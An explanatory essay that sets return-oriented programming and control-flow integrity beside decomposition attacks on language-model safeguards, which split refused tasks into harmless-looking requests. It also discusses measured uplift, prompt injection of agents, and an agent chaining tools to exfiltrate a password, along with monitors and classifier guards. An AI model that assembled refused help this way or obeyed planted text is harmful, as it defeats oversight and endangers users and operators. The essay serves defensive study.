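# Whether AI safeguards can hold when harm is assembled from harmless parts

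## How harmless parts make a harmful whole, in software and in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks for users. The companies that run them add safeguards to stop them from helping with things like fraud or weapons. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most services judge each request on its own. A person who wants something the model would refuse can therefore try to split the task into smaller requests, each permissible and of a kind that honest people also send, and combine the answers. Researchers call this decomposition.

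Computer security faced a similar problem in the late 1990s. Operating system makers had begun to stop attackers from running their own code inside other people's programs, so attackers started using the code already in those programs. The software case is older and much better documented than the language-model case.

### Buffer overflows and non-executable memory

A running program sets aside stretches of memory, called buffers, for input such as a name or a web address. The programming languages C and C++ do not automatically check that the input fits. If the programmer forgot to add a check, input that is too long spills into the neighbouring memory. This is called a buffer overflow. When one function calls another, the processor stores the address where it should resume afterwards, called the return address, on the stack, a region of memory that holds temporary data for function calls.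 The return address is often just beyond the buffer, so an attacker can use an overflow to overwrite it and choose where the processor goes next.

The bug has been hard to eliminate. In February 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI still found it prevalent. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* listed it among the "unforgivable defects" because good remedies exist, above all programming languages that make such errors impossible.

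In the classic attack, the overlong input contained machine instructions, and the new return address pointed to them. This worked because computers keep code and data in the same memory, and the hardware had no tag to distinguish instructions from user input, according to *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a Portland State University course page. The remedy was to add such a tag. Under a rule called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), the operating system marks each page of memory as writable or executable, never both. Input goes into writable memory, so the processor will not run it. Intel and AMD built support for the rule into their processors, and Windows, Linux and other systems adopted it. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, judged the rule practical and low in overhead, except for programs that generate code as they run, such as web browsers.

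W⊕X blocks foreign code but lets the program's own code run in any order. In 1997 a security researcher known as Solar Designer showed that an attacker could exploit this by pointing the overwritten return address to a whole function in libc, the standard C library that nearly every Unix program loads. Defenders tolerated this for some years because they thought that an attacker could only call one function after another, without loops or branches, and that the maintainers of libc could always remove the most useful functions.

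### A chain that adds two numbers

Return-oriented programming (ROP) escapes both limits by using pieces much smaller than functions. A gadget is a short piece of code already in a program that an attacker can reuse for another purpose. In ROP, it is typically two to five instructions long and ends in a return instruction, which takes the next word off the stack and jumps to the address it contains. Normally the jump leads back to the calling function, but if an attacker has written a list of gadget addresses on the stack, each return leads to the next gadget. As Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues explain in *Return-Oriented Programming*, the position on the stack then determines what runs next, as the processor's instruction pointer does in an ordinary program.

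In a toy example, a processor has two registers, A and B, each of which holds one number. The program it runs happens to contain four gadgets, at addresses 100, 200, 300 and 400. The aim is to add 2 and 3 and store the sum in memory location 5000. The stack holds eight words, which the processor reads from the top.

| Order | Word on the stack | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Jump to a gadget that takes the next word off the stack into A |
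| 2 | 2 | A now holds 2 |
| 3 | 200 | Jump to a gadget that takes the next word off the stack into B |
| 4 | 3 | B now holds 3 |
| 5 | 300 | Jump to a gadget that adds B to A, so that A holds 5 |
| 6 | 200 | Jump to the gadget at 200 again |
| 7 | 5000 | B now holds 5000 |
| 8 | 400 | Jump to a gadget that stores A in the location B names: location 5000 holds 5 |

None of the four gadgets is malicious. Almost any program has to load, add and store numbers, and this code existed before anyone thought of the sum. The gadget at 200 runs twice, unchanged, first to fetch a number and then to fetch a location. The result also depends on the order. If words 6 to 8 move ahead of words 3 to 5, the same gadgets run on the same numbers, but location 5000 ends up holding 2. Because the list determines what the gadgets do together, an inspector who examined them one at a time would find nothing to object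 to.

Szekeres and colleagues conclude that no policy can stop an attack once it has reached this stage, because the system cannot forbid valid code already in the program from running. A defence has to act earlier, for instance at the jumps, where control-flow integrity checks each destination while the program runs. The chained form also doesn't prove bad intent. In *Hiding in the Particles*, Borrello, Coppa and D'Elia (2020) rewrote 95.1 percent of the functions in a standard suite of Linux tools as ROP chains, to show that the technique can protect legitimate software from reverse engineering.

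### How much ordinary code is enough

The toy program was written to contain the four gadgets the example needed. Whether real programs contain the gadgets an attacker needs is an empirical question. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007), the paper that made ROP famous, argues that any sufficiently large body of code for x86 processors, the family in most desktop computers, contains enough useful sequences for an attacker who controls the stack to carry out any computation. This includes loops and branches, and the attacker doesn't need to call any functions.

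Part of the reason is how x86 code is written. Its instructions vary in length and have no gaps between them. Shacham compares them to English without spaces, in which a reader who starts in the wrong place finds "dress" inside "address". A processor that starts in the middle of an instruction likewise finds other valid instructions that no programmer or compiler put there. In one version of libc, Shacham counted 5,483 bytes with the value that encodes a return, or one in every 178 bytes examined. Of these, 3,429 were real return instructions, and the other 2,054 were accidental parts of additions, jump distances and constants. A search of the whole library took 1.6 seconds and found thousands of usable sequences.

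Shacham used these to build by hand a set of gadgets for loading, storing, arithmetic, logic, branching and calls to the operating system. They were less tidy than the toy ones. The most convenient sequence for addition also overwrote a word of the chain, so Shacham had to arrange the stack to make the overwrite harmless. Attackers are limited to the sequences in the code, but they can often build a missing part from others. For example, the library had no convenient sequence for multiplication, but addition and logic can be used instead.

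One library is weak evidence for a claim about any large body of code, and Shacham called the claim a conjecture. A later journal paper by Roemer and colleagues, including Shacham, added a much harder case, the SPARC processor, whose instructions all have the same length and so contain no accidental ones. A 1.3-megabyte system library still supplied a complete set of gadgets, from more than 4,000 intended function endings. Other groups then extended the method to several more processor families. Roemer and colleagues note that on most systems an attacker needs only a short chain that switches the memory protection off, after which injected code runs as before. Arbitrary computation from gadgets alone matters on machines where nobody can switch the protection off, such as the iPhone and one make of voting machine.

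### Decomposition

For language models the pieces are requests and their answers. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define decomposition formally. Let h be a harmful goal and q₁, …, q_k a sequence of requests. The sequence is a decomposition of h if

q₁ ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, and q_i ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k,

where ⊨ means "suffices to accomplish". Together the requests achieve h, and none does so alone.

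The second condition is weaker than it looks, because a request can fall short of h and still be one that no provider should grant. An ordinary refusal is enough to handle such a request. Sun and colleagues set stricter requirements for the tasks in their test set. The service must refuse the whole task when someone asks for it outright, and the attacker's own, weaker model must be unable to do it unaided. Each piece, seen by itself, must also be a request that a safeguard ought to allow. Decomposition is a separate problem because every piece is permissible.

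Suppose a museum hides a prize in one of its forty rooms and sets up its chatbot to keep the location secret. The printed clue says that the room faces north, has a clock and opens before nine. A player asks the chatbot which rooms face north (twelve), which have a clock (nine) and which open before nine (seven). Only one room is on all three lists. Here k is 3, h is the location of the prize, and no single answer gives it away. Visitors who have never heard of the prize ask about opening times every day. Their questions are matched benign requests, meaning honest requests for the same information that the player needs as one piece. If three friends each ask one question from their own phones and compare lists in the café, they are pooling the answers outside the service, so the museum never sees the combination.

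Real cases look much the same. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a threat report on people who sought remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of the hiring process. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which genuine applicants also want.

Brown and colleagues also measure how much the attacker gains from decomposition. The attacker uses a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them. The weak model splits the task, the strong one answers the pieces, and the weak one assembles the result. Uplift is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes this way minus the share the weak model completes alone. On fifty biology questions, OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, gave the right answer 1.3 percent of the time when asked directly, largely because it refused. Decomposition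 raised the figure to 45.3 percent. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of that, and Brown and colleagues had kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong, which lowers the baseline. Even so, the strong model supplied knowledge it would have withheld if asked directly.

The sequences in such studies are short. The benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) has 253 harmful tasks, each split into three to nine parts, with an average of six. Three separate filter models judged every part without seeing the task it came from, and people checked a sample of 150. Pramod and colleagues use three to thirteen requests per task, and Sun and colleagues use 365 pieces for 91 tasks, about four each. In these studies, "harmless" means that a filter or a person who saw only that piece found nothing wrong with it.

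### A malicious user and a hijacked agent

Harm from harmless parts can arise in two situations. In one, the user is the attacker, like the player in the museum or the applicant with the false name. In the other, the user is honest and has given a job to an agent, a model that acts through tools such as e-mail or a file system. An outsider plants text where the agent will read it, for instance in a web page or a message, and the agent follows that text as if its user had written it. Researchers call this prompt injection. It can involve splitting a harmful task into harmless parts, but it doesn't have to.

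Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, study attacks that chain harmless tools together, and explicitly compare them to return-oriented programming (ROP). One of their examples pairs a tool that checks configuration files and writes a report with a tool that sends reports to colleagues. The checker has no network access, and the sender has no permission to open files with passwords in them. An agent that runs one after the other can still carry a password out of the company, because both tools use the same workspace. Agents built on three of Google's Gemini Flash models completed between 72.9 and 84.5 percent of such chains when no safeguards were in place. Five scanners that inspect each tool separately before installation flagged none of them, as one would expect, since the tools contain nothing to flag. Not all of these chains began with planted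 text; some began with a routine-looking work order from outside that somebody passed to the agent.

Hijacked agents and malicious users call for different defences. A hijacked agent takes all its steps in one place, where its operator can record them, and the honest user has every reason to cooperate. The operator can also use information-flow control, which tracks which text came from the user and which from elsewhere, and limits what the outside text may influence. When the user is malicious, the operator can't rely on this division because every request comes from the attacker. The attacker may also carry out the decisive step, putting the answers together, on their own computer.

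Tests of monitors, programs that watch a conversation and raise an alarm, support this. Pramod and colleagues scored monitors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On planted text, monitors that looked for harmful content scored 0.52, while those that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.99. The latter scored 0.95 on decomposition. No monitor was good at telling when a decomposed task turned harmful. A single model wrote the agent's side of the conversations and most of the simulated tool results, so the scores may overstate how well the monitors work.

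### Counting mistakes

A single-request safeguard, whether built into the model or run as a separate filter, checks only the current request or answer. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to assess new ones. In the museum example, it could detect that the third question completes the set, provided the same visitor asked all three.

Researchers compare the two kinds of safeguard with a few rates. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless requests and 80 requests that are pieces of 20 harmful tasks, four to a task. Its safeguard blocks 100 of the harmless requests and 8 of the pieces. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks, is 1 percent. Recall, the share of harmful items that it catches, is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. Of the 108 blocked requests, 100 were harmless, because harmless requests far outnumber the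 others.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful tasks for which the attacker obtains every necessary piece, and the same recall can produce different rates. If the 8 blocked pieces belong to 8 different tasks, the attacker gets every piece for 12 of the 20 tasks, and the rate is 60 percent. If they all belong to the same 2 tasks, the attacker gets every piece for 18, and the rate is 90 percent. Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful once the attacker has all the pieces, even if the answers are too faulty to fit together, so that the model's mistakes aren't counted as successes for the safeguard.

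An average false positive rate can also hide which users are wrongly refused most often. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 harmless requests are matched benign requests, and the safeguard cannot tell them from an attacker's pieces. It will then block them at the same rate as the attacker's pieces, about 10 percent, or 20 requests. The other 80 wrongful refusals fall on the remaining 9,800 requests, a rate of 0.8 percent. The overall rate is still 1 percent, but honest users who need one of the sensitive pieces are refused about ten times as often as that. For this reason Sun and colleagues set separate limits of 1 percent for matched benign requests and 0.5 percent for unrelated traffic.

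Those limits would allow 51 wrongful refusals in the example. Pramod and colleagues, who count whole conversations and treat an alarm as a call for human review, report recall at a false-positive rate of up to 10 percent. That rate would allow 1,000 wrongful refusals among the same 10,000 requests, so a monitor that does well in their tests could still be far too disruptive to use as an automatic block.

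## What control-flow integrity achieved and where it fell short

Control-flow integrity (CFI) is a defence that checks, while a program runs, that each jump, call or return goes to a permitted destination. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues proposed it in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005), two years before Shacham published the paper that made return-oriented programming (ROP) famous. Attackers were already redirecting programs to whole library functions, and Abadi and colleagues wanted to stop such redirection, whatever bug made it possible.

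*On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024) reports that all the most common operating systems supported some form of CFI by 2024. CFI stops many attacks and makes others harder, but it can't stop an attack that uses only permitted transfers. Much of the later research concerns how many such attacks remain.

### The graph and the labels

A processor runs instructions one after another until a jump, a call or a return sends it elsewhere. Some of these transfers are direct, meaning the destination is written into the code, and W⊕X prevents attackers from changing it. In an indirect transfer, the program looks up the destination as it runs, often in memory that holds data. Anyone who can write to that memory can change where the program goes.

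Abadi and colleagues first analyse the finished program and draw its control-flow graph, a map with an arrow for every transfer the program may make. They then write a numeric label into the code at each place where an indirect transfer may arrive. Places that can be reached from the same calls or returns share a label. Finally, they insert a few instructions before each indirect transfer. These instructions compare the label at the destination with the one the graph requires, and stop the program if they differ.

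Their own example is a program that sorts one list in ascending order and another in descending order. Its function sort2 calls sort twice, first passing the address of lt, which tests whether one number is less than another, and then the address of gt, which tests whether it is greater. Each time, sort calls the comparison function at the address it received.

| Indirect transfer | Permitted destinations | Label |
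|---|---|---|
| sort calls a comparison function | The start of lt or the start of gt | 17 |
| lt or gt returns | The point in sort just after that call | 23 |
| sort returns | The points in sort2 just after the first and the second call | 55 |

Suppose an attacker overflows a buffer and replaces the address of lt with that of a library function that runs system commands. That function lacks the label 17, so the program stops before the call. It also stops if the new address points to the middle of a function, where many ROP gadgets are.

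The method depends on three assumptions, which Abadi and colleagues spelled out because "assumptions are often vulnerabilities". The numbers that serve as labels must not occur anywhere else in the code, or an attacker could find a destination that happens to carry the right number. Attackers must not be able to change the code, or they could remove the checks. They must also be unable to run data as code, or they could put the right label at the start of their own instructions.

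Under these assumptions, they proved that the method works on a simplified machine. The state of the machine consists of the code memory M_c, the data memory M_d, the registers R and the address pc of the next instruction. The program takes ordinary steps, one instruction at a time. Between them the attacker may take steps of the form

(M_c | M_d, R, pc) → (M_c | M_d′, R, pc),

where M_d′ can be anything. In other words, the attacker may replace all of the program's data at any moment. (The full rule also lets the attacker change most registers, except for the few that the checks use.) The proof shows that a program with correct labels and checks stays within its graph however the two kinds of step alternate. Several other defences of the time depended on a secret, such as a random arrangement of the program in memory, and failed once an attacker learned or guessed it.

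The checks made standard benchmark programs 16 percent slower on average and 45 percent slower in the worst case. Abadi and colleagues also examined several well-known attacks by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped all of them except the Nimda worm and some similar attacks. These exceptions made a program misread text, such as a web address, and launch a dangerous command through a route that the graph permits.

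### One call and five permitted functions

The proof guarantees that a program stays within its graph, but the graph may contain more arrows than the programmer intended. Becker and colleagues note that working out exactly where a pointer can lead is in general undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it for every program. Designers therefore have to permit either too much or too little. Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues point out in *Out Of Control* (2014) that if the analysis overlooks a comparison function that a program passes to sort, the check will shut the program down during normal use. To avoid this, designers tend to permit too much.

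One widespread rule relies on a function's signature, which is the types of data it takes and returns. The CFI scheme in LLVM, a popular set of tools for building compilers, lets an indirect call reach any eligible function whose signature matches. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* that this can leave many valid targets when the signature is common.

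Suppose an office program has a menu with five commands: open, print, rename, archive and delete. Each command is a function that takes a file name and returns a number to report whether it succeeded. When the user picks a command, the program stores the address of the matching function, and a single line of code then calls it. The check at that line accepts any of the five functions because they have the same signature. If the user picks "open", an attacker who can write to memory can then replace the stored address with that of the delete function. The check still passes, and the program deletes the file.

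If the program has 2,000 functions, the check has ruled out 1,995 of them, or 99.75 percent. The attack still works, because the attacker needed only one of the remaining five. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about a popular score for CFI schemes, the average share of destinations that a scheme rules out. In a program with 10 megabytes of code, a score of 99 percent leaves about 100,000 possible destinations, while a ROP attack needs only a handful of gadgets. A good average can also hide a single call that still has a very large number of possible destinations.

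In practice, an attacker usually has few functions to choose from. Becker and colleagues extracted the sets of interchangeable functions from Android and Windows software with signature-based checks, and found that most sets had only one member. An attacker who controls a call restricted to one of those sets can't redirect it to a different function. A few sets were much larger, though, and the sets don't show how dangerous their members are.

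Designers can also make the graph more precise. Abadi and colleagues suggested giving a program several copies of a function, each with its own callers, so that each copy has fewer places to return to. This doesn't help in the menu example, because the program must be able to call all five functions from the same line.

### Returns and shadow stacks

Researchers call the arrows for calls and jumps forward edges and the arrows for returns backward edges. Labels are especially imprecise for backward edges. A function that copies text may have hundreds of callers, and its label permits a return to any of them, but the only correct destination is normally the place it was most recently called from.

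A shadow stack keeps track of that place. It is a second stack that holds only return addresses, in memory that the attacker cannot change. In the common design, each call stores the return address on both stacks, and each return compares the two copies. When sort2 calls sort for the second time, both stacks receive the address just after the second call. If an attacker changes the copy on the ordinary stack to the address just after the first call, a label check would pass, because both places carry the label 55. But the two copies no longer match, so the program stops. The same comparison defeats basic ROP, which depends on false return addresses.

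The second stack is hard to protect because it changes with every call, so the system can't make it read-only. Abadi and colleagues kept it in a separate segment of memory, a feature of the x86 processors of the time, and used CFI to keep other code from reaching it. The benchmark programs then ran 21 percent slower on average than without any protection. Some later software versions just hide the stack at a random address, which works only until the attacker finds it. Becker and colleagues report that Microsoft tested a software version called Return Flow Guard but found it vulnerable to information leaks and to an attack that exploited a brief gap in timing.

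Microsoft now relies on hardware instead. Intel processors since the eleventh generation can keep a shadow stack in special pages of memory that ordinary write instructions cannot change. The processor's call and return instructions store and compare the return addresses, so most existing programs don't need recompiling. Becker and colleagues consider this stronger than the software versions because an attacker who controls all of a program's ordinary memory still can't alter the stored addresses.

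ARM processors, which most phones use, offer an alternative to the shadow stack called pointer authentication. The processor computes a short cryptographic code from the return address, a secret key and the current position in the stack. It stores the code in unused bits of the address and verifies it before the return. This takes no extra memory but is less exact. Different calls can use the same position in the stack, so an attacker may be able to substitute a return address from an earlier call, whose code is still valid.

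### Attacks that use only permitted transfers

Precise checks were slow, and many schemes needed the program's source code, which makers of commercial software rarely publish. In the early 2010s, several groups therefore designed looser schemes that worked on compiled programs and used only two or three labels. One label might cover every function an indirect call could reach, and another every place a function could return to. Abadi and colleagues had expected even a scheme this coarse to provide significant guarantees, because it would still prevent jumps into the middle of functions.

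Göktaş and colleagues examined whether those guarantees were enough. Such schemes can rule out more than 98 percent of the bytes in a program's code as destinations. Attackers can still use two kinds of gadget, stretches of code that begin at the start of a function and stretches that begin just after a call. These are longer than ordinary ROP gadgets and have more unwanted side effects, so chaining them takes more care. Göktaş and colleagues nevertheless built a working attack on Internet Explorer 8 that obeyed the rules of the strictest of three schemes. They worked from a deliberately conservative model of those rules rather than a running copy of the scheme.

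In 2015 Schuster and colleagues described another attack that coarse schemes permit, counterfeit object-oriented programming. C++ programs often group data into objects, and an object may contain a pointer to a table of its functions. The attacker creates fake objects whose pointers lead to real functions, which the program then calls in the normal way. According to Becker and colleagues, this works against Control Flow Guard, the coarse scheme in Windows, and against the simple label checks built into Intel and ARM processors. It doesn't work against LLVM's scheme or Microsoft's newer eXtended Flow Guard, which both check types, so greater precision does stop some real attacks.

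Carlini and colleagues asked how much an attacker could still do if the graph were perfect. They defined an ideal scheme, fully-precise static CFI, which permits a transfer if and only if some harmless run of the program makes it. Nobody knows how to build this scheme in practice, and any stricter set of fixed rules would break the program. The ideal scheme would still permit all five functions in the menu example, because honest users sometimes choose each of them.

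An attacker can therefore take transfers from different harmless runs and join them into a new sequence. Carlini and colleagues call this control-flow bending. If E is the set of permitted transfers, the attack follows a path

s₀ → s₁ → … → s_n, with (s_{i−1}, s_i) in E for every i from 1 to n.

There may be no harmless run that follows the whole path. The scheme cannot detect this, because it checks each transfer separately and keeps no record of the earlier ones.

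Carlini and colleagues studied six real programs under the ideal scheme, assuming that the attacker could write anywhere in a program's memory, but only at one point during the run. Powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six. In some cases, calls to the standard library were enough to carry out any computation on the program's memory. A shadow stack, which does keep a record of earlier calls, stopped the attacker from running arbitrary code in three of the six programs. Carlini and colleagues concluded that CFI is broken without a shadow stack, and that with one it is neither useless nor fully secure.

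### Attacks that change only data

CFI restricts where a program goes, but not which data it uses. Suppose a user of the office program chooses to delete a draft, and an attacker changes the stored file name to that of the company accounts. The program calls the function the user chose, from the usual place, but deletes the wrong file. Even a complete record of the program's jumps, calls and returns could look the same as for a normal deletion. Carlini and colleagues give a similar example, in which an attacker changes the value that records whether a user is an administrator. The program then takes a different path, but one it would also take for a real administrator.

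Early attacks of this kind changed particular values that granted privileges, so they depended on what the program stored. Hu and colleagues showed in 2016 that the method is far more general. They found loops in real programs that an attacker can steer by changing the data on each pass. The ordinary operations inside the loop, such as adding or copying numbers, carry out a computation the attacker chose. They called this data-oriented programming. Like ROP, it builds a new program from pieces of an old one, but it leaves every return address and function pointer intact.

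What an attacker can achieve this way depends on the operations in the loop. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, still consider it a practical threat, because many programs also make sensitive requests to the operating system with data that the attacker can change. CFI was never meant to stop such attacks. A defence has to protect the data itself or prevent the memory error that lets the attacker change it.

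### How much software uses CFI

Two studies have measured how widely software makers use CFI. Becker and colleagues examined more than 77,000 files from 33 versions of Android, along with two preview versions of Windows. *Twenty years later*, by Houy and Bartel, examined about 610,000 programs and libraries from 102 versions of Android and two Linux systems, Debian and Ubuntu. The figures below cover only forward edges.

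| Software | Share of files with CFI | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 preview | 97% | Becker and colleagues |
| Xiaomi 13 phone | 48% of programs, 65% of libraries | Becker and colleagues |
| Google Pixel 7 phone | 7% of programs, 17% of libraries | Becker and colleagues |
| Google's Android 13 | 29% of all files | Houy and Bartel |
| Debian, 2022 | 0.2% of all files | Houy and Bartel |
| Ubuntu, 2022 | 0.1% of all files | Houy and Bartel |

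The two results for Google's phones probably differ because the studies counted different things. Becker and colleagues list kernel modules, which extend the core of the operating system, separately from programs and libraries. All 241 kernel modules on the Pixel 7 had CFI. Including them raises the phone's share with CFI from 15 to 29 percent, almost exactly the figure that Houy and Bartel report.

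The studies also differ on the trend. Houy and Bartel found that the share of protected files rose from about 3 percent before Android 10 to 29 percent in Android 13. Becker and colleagues found little progress in Google's generic versions of Android, which contain no kernel modules. The share of protected programs was about 9 percent in both Android 12 and Android 14, while the share of protected libraries fell from 11 to 8 percent. Much of the protection on Android therefore seems to be in the kernel rather than in ordinary programs.

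Even the protected programs on Android are less secure than one would expect from the figures. A program usually loads several libraries, and LLVM's scheme has no list of valid destinations in a library without CFI, so it allows any indirect call into one. Every protected program that Becker and colleagues examined loaded at least one such library. On the phones they compared, 76 to 88 percent of the libraries that a protected program loaded were unprotected on average. The standard library libc, which contains many gadgets, was never protected. Becker and colleagues conclude that CFI on Android brings almost no benefit until it covers everything.

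Windows comes much closer to full coverage, though at the time of the study the newer checks on types existed only in preview versions. About 86 percent of the files in the preview version studied had these checks, and another 12 percent had only the coarse ones.

Old code accounts for some of the delay. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues explain that CFI can break a working program if its code doesn't strictly follow the rules of the C language, for example by calling a function through a pointer of a slightly different type. The check stops the program even though it does no harm. Developers then have to find and correct each case, or leave the check off.

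### Defences that fail when their assumptions change

A defence may also fail because somebody uses it in a setting its designers did not anticipate. Jacobs and colleagues call this fragility, which they define as a defence's tendency to fail when assumptions about its use, its attackers or the other defences around it no longer hold.

Jacobs and colleagues built a map of memory attacks. Each point on the map is something an attacker can do, such as write to an arbitrary address, and each arrow is a step from one ability to the next. A defence removes some arrows. A computer searches for any remaining route from the initial bug to a goal such as running arbitrary code. They modelled 40 defences this way, along with the other protections each one assumes.

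One of their examples is a program that combines C or C++ with Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects code that could misuse memory. Such programs are common because many organisations are replacing old code one part at a time. Suppose the C part has CFI but contains a bug, and the Rust part has no bugs. An attacker uses the bug to overwrite a function pointer that the Rust part will use later. The checks in the C part don't run, because the Rust part makes the call. The Rust part has no such checks, because its compiler rules out invalid pointers within Rust code. The attacker can therefore redirect the program, even though either defence would have prevented this if it had covered the whole program.

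Mergendahl and colleagues had already demonstrated this kind of attack. Jacobs and colleagues used their map to test whether stronger CFI would prevent it. They combined Rust with a precise forward-edge scheme and Intel's hardware shadow stack, one of the strongest combinations in real use. In the model, each side was secure by itself, but the two together again let the attacker reach the goal.

They then looked for defences on the C side that would work safely with Rust. The model produced 55 minimal combinations of defences that blocked every attack on C code alone, but only four of these remained secure alongside Rust. All four prevent invalid pointers from arising. Many of the others let an invalid pointer exist and catch it only when the program uses it, which is too late if the Rust part uses it first. These results assume that the two parts share memory freely, with no isolation between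 them.

Whether the assumptions hold also depends on the hardware. Graphics processors, which now run most machine-learning work, generally lack the W⊕X rule, so an attacker can overwrite the code directly without redirecting control flow. In the model, every defence that protects only control flow, including CFI, failed without the rule, while defences that prevent memory errors were unaffected.

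The map probably makes CFI look stronger than it is, because it treats an arrow as fully blocked if a defence is designed to block it. It leaves out imprecision like that in the menu example. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such weaknesses to separate tests on real programs.

### Hardening old code or replacing it

Defenders of CFI reply that it was never supposed to work alone. In *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety*, Erlingsson (2025), one of CFI's inventors, argues for combining it with three other protections. Erlingsson accepts that attackers will still be able to change what a program does. The aim is to keep them from gaining complete control, the kind of control that makes memory errors so much more damaging than most other bugs.

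The first of the other protections isolates the stack, so a memory error can't change return addresses or local variables. The second divides the rest of the program's data into many separate regions, such as one per object type, which makes it hard for an overflow in one object to reach a useful target in another. The last scrambles pointers with secret values, so an attacker can't easily forge one. Together with CFI, these protections limit the attacker to orderly sequences of calls between compatible functions. They would make the swap in the menu example much harder, since the attacker would have to reach the stored address and then forge a valid replacement.

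All of these protections are already in use. Windows 10, Android and Chrome enforce some form of CFI, and Apple uses signed pointers throughout its software. Erlingsson reports that attacks which take complete control of Apple devices have become rarer since the company began to introduce such defences in 2019, and that the market price of these attacks has risen sharply. Erlingsson attributes only part of this improvement to the defences, and it is hard to tell how much CFI contributed because Apple made many other changes over the same period.

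Results were more mixed when CFI was tested by itself. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues chose four serious vulnerabilities, each from a different class that attackers commonly exploit. They compiled the affected programs with and without LLVM's CFI and ran publicly available attacks against both versions. CFI blocked two of the attacks, and in the other two cases it failed or only limited the damage. Four cases are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the results fit the theory, since CFI can act only when an attack changes the flow of control.

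Erlingsson also expects some attacks to get past the full set of protections. For example, a browser contains an engine that runs JavaScript programs. An attacker who corrupts the instructions given to that engine may gain a great deal of power without misdirecting the browser's own code. Erlingsson adds that attackers are inventive and can now use AI models to search for such openings, so defenders should be ready to close new gaps as they appear.

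The more thorough alternative is to remove the memory errors themselves. In the map that Jacobs and colleagues built, an attacker had no route to any goal if the program was written entirely in the safe part of Rust, even without other defences. The obstacle is the amount of existing code. Erlingsson cites estimates that rewriting the most important C and C++ software will take a decade or more. Google plans to use Rust for most new low-level code in Android, but Becker and colleagues found an average of only 14 Rust files per version of Android 13 they examined. None of the Rust files in their study had CFI, so for now they add to the unprotected libraries that older programs may load.

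Memory tagging offers some of the same benefit without a rewrite. The processor attaches a small tag to each block of memory and a matching tag to each pointer that may use it. If a program uses a pointer to access a block with a different tag, the processor can stop the program before the error does damage. Android has supported ARM's version since Android 12, but Becker and colleagues reported in 2024 that it was still off by default. In September 2025 Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which builds on the same technique, for the iPhone 17.

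## The case for judging each answer on its own, and the proofs against it

Single-request safeguards check each exchange separately, much as control-flow integrity (CFI) without a shadow stack checks each jump or return separately. The case for them is that they take few resources to run, work immediately, treat first-time users like everyone else, and don't require a record of each person's past requests.

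Safeguards that judge each answer on its own also stop people who simply ask. When Brown and colleagues put their biology questions to GPT-5 directly, it mostly refused. People can often get around such a refusal, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safeguard can let some harmful answers through and still prevent most of the harm. This is because amateurs can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and they need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of a long scientific process.

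Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Their most successful tester obtained detailed answers to six of ten forbidden questions, so they assume a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step is about 0.6 percent (0.6¹⁰) for a ten-step process and about 0.004 percent for a twenty-step one. They don't offer this as a precise estimate. Independence is doubtful, since an attacker who fails at one step can reword the question or look for the answer elsewhere.

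### How a classifier guard works

The first safeguard is training the model to decline harmful requests, which adds nothing to the cost of running it. But people have found many jailbreaks, ways of wording a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. Sharma and colleagues tried a large set of them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with questions about chemical weapons, and 86 percent succeeded when the model had only its refusal training.

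Providers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that sort text into harmless and harmful. Sharma and colleagues start with what they call a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers of each kind, and other programs translate them, reword them and add known jailbreaks. The developers then train two smaller language models on the results, one to judge requests and one to judge answers. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and train again.

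As the main model writes, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the scores run 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.63. The service stops at the fourth token, and the user sees only what came before. The service can't undo a stop, so later training increasingly uses the highest score so far instead of the latest one. This makes a single false alarm in a harmless answer count as a serious error.

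Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But this version would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for a real service.

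A later version was far more practical. It increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 percent, and it cut the success rate of the chemical weapons jailbreaks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. That last figure comes from an automated test, so the best evidence of resistance to human attackers comes from a different system than the best evidence of practicality.

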